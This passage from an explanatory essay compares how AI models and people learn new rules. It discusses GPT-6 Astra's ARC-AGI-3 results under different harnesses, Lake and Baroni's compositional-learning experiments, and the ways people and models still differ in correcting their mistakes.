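| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. On games it solved with both, it was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

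OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the finding.

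Memory loss therefore caused much of the apparent inability to learn new rules. A person who forgot everything after each move except a page of notes would probably play badly too, even if they understood each position well. People remember their earlier moves without effort, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer test for comparing models with people on learning a new game. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide which information it will need later, which also matters. It is the fairer test for comparing different companies' models, because they all get the same interface.

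Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

Astra also learned the games with less trial and error than people did. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games.

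That comparison probably favours the model a little. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had little reason to save actions. Trying a move to see what happens may also take a person less time and effort than thinking it through. The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817, as much as about 1,470 human attempts at $12.78 each, before bonuses.

In its notes on the games, Astra translated what it saw into a compact notation of its own, similar to algebra or computer code, which recorded the positions of objects, the rules and the planned moves. In another test, where it could run programs, it wrote software for each game. For the maze game, it began with a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols.

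In a sense, Astra reduced an unfamiliar problem to a familiar one by turning a strange game into a programming problem. This worked because the translation kept the details that mattered and Astra checked its predictions against what happened. Someone who answers the altered cowboy riddle with the name of a horse also reduces it to a familiar problem, but ignores the detail that makes it different.

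OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that there is no room left to improve. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and a clear jump in ability, but doesn't regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect, which is true of few situations outside games.

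The designers' account of the earlier versions gives another reason for caution. The scored games were not public, but their format was, and developers had about six months to train models on similar games. If OpenAI did so, Astra's score shows that it can learn a new game of a familiar type, but is weaker evidence about its performance on unfamiliar types of problem.

### Learning a new rule from a few examples

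People are good at combining a new word with rules they already know. Someone who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks on such commands. A network that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". Fascendini and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that models match patterns rather than acquire general rules.

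They don't mention a later experiment by Lake and Baroni that supports a different conclusion. In 2023 the pair trained a network on a long series of tiny invented languages. Each had its own words and rules, so memorising one didn't help with the next, and the network had to practise working out a language from a few examples. For instance, if "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red circles, the network had to infer that "wif fep" meant three green circles.

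When Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same new language, both gave exactly the right answer about 80% of the time. People and the network also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word separately when a rule called for a different order. The earlier networks therefore failed because of how the researchers had trained them, not because neural networks in general can't combine known parts.

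However, the network failed on kinds of combination it had not practised, such as instructions that required longer answers than any in its training. It had also practised on a vast number of invented languages, while the people had only their ordinary experience of language. That experience is extensive, so the comparison doesn't show how many examples each would need when starting from nothing. But unlike the network, people could apply what they knew to a strange new task without special practice.

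This fits the finding that small transformers can learn new tasks from a prompt once their training has included enough different ones. Varied practice seems to teach a model how to learn within a certain range of problems. Large language models get some of this practice from ordinary text, which often introduces a term or rule and then uses it. Researchers don't yet know how far the ability extends beyond that range, and a benchmark can test this only while its tasks are still unlike anything in training.

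### Which differences remain

People also rely too much on familiar solutions. Crooks and McNeil's students did so after a few minutes of practice, even though they could find the short method without the practice. In the riddle study, most models did so much more often than people, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. People and models therefore differ in degree, and the models differ more from one another than the average model does from people.

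The gap between people and AI models has narrowed fastest in learning the rules of a new game. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from almost total failure to using fewer actions than people in about six months, at least when they could keep their reasoning. These results don't yet extend to open-ended situations where nobody has defined what counts as winning.

People and models differ more fundamentally in what happens after a mistake. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, many students dropped their habit of using a long method after meeting one problem it couldn't solve. Only 24 of the 81 students used the short method on both of the first two test problems, before they met that problem, but at least 44 used it on both of the next two.

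A language model can also change its approach within a conversation, as the experiments with examples in prompts show. But its parameters don't change while people use it, so it loses what it learned from a correction once the correction is no longer in the prompt. Software can save notes and show them to the model later, but Astra's lower scores in the standard harness suggest that a model's notes may leave out something it needs.

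People also don't all make the same mistake. Most answered the car wash question correctly, so asking several of them would usually have produced the right answer. A model that is always wrong on a question gives all its users the same wrong answer, though retraining can remove the error for all of them at once. People who have fallen into a habit each have to break it individually.
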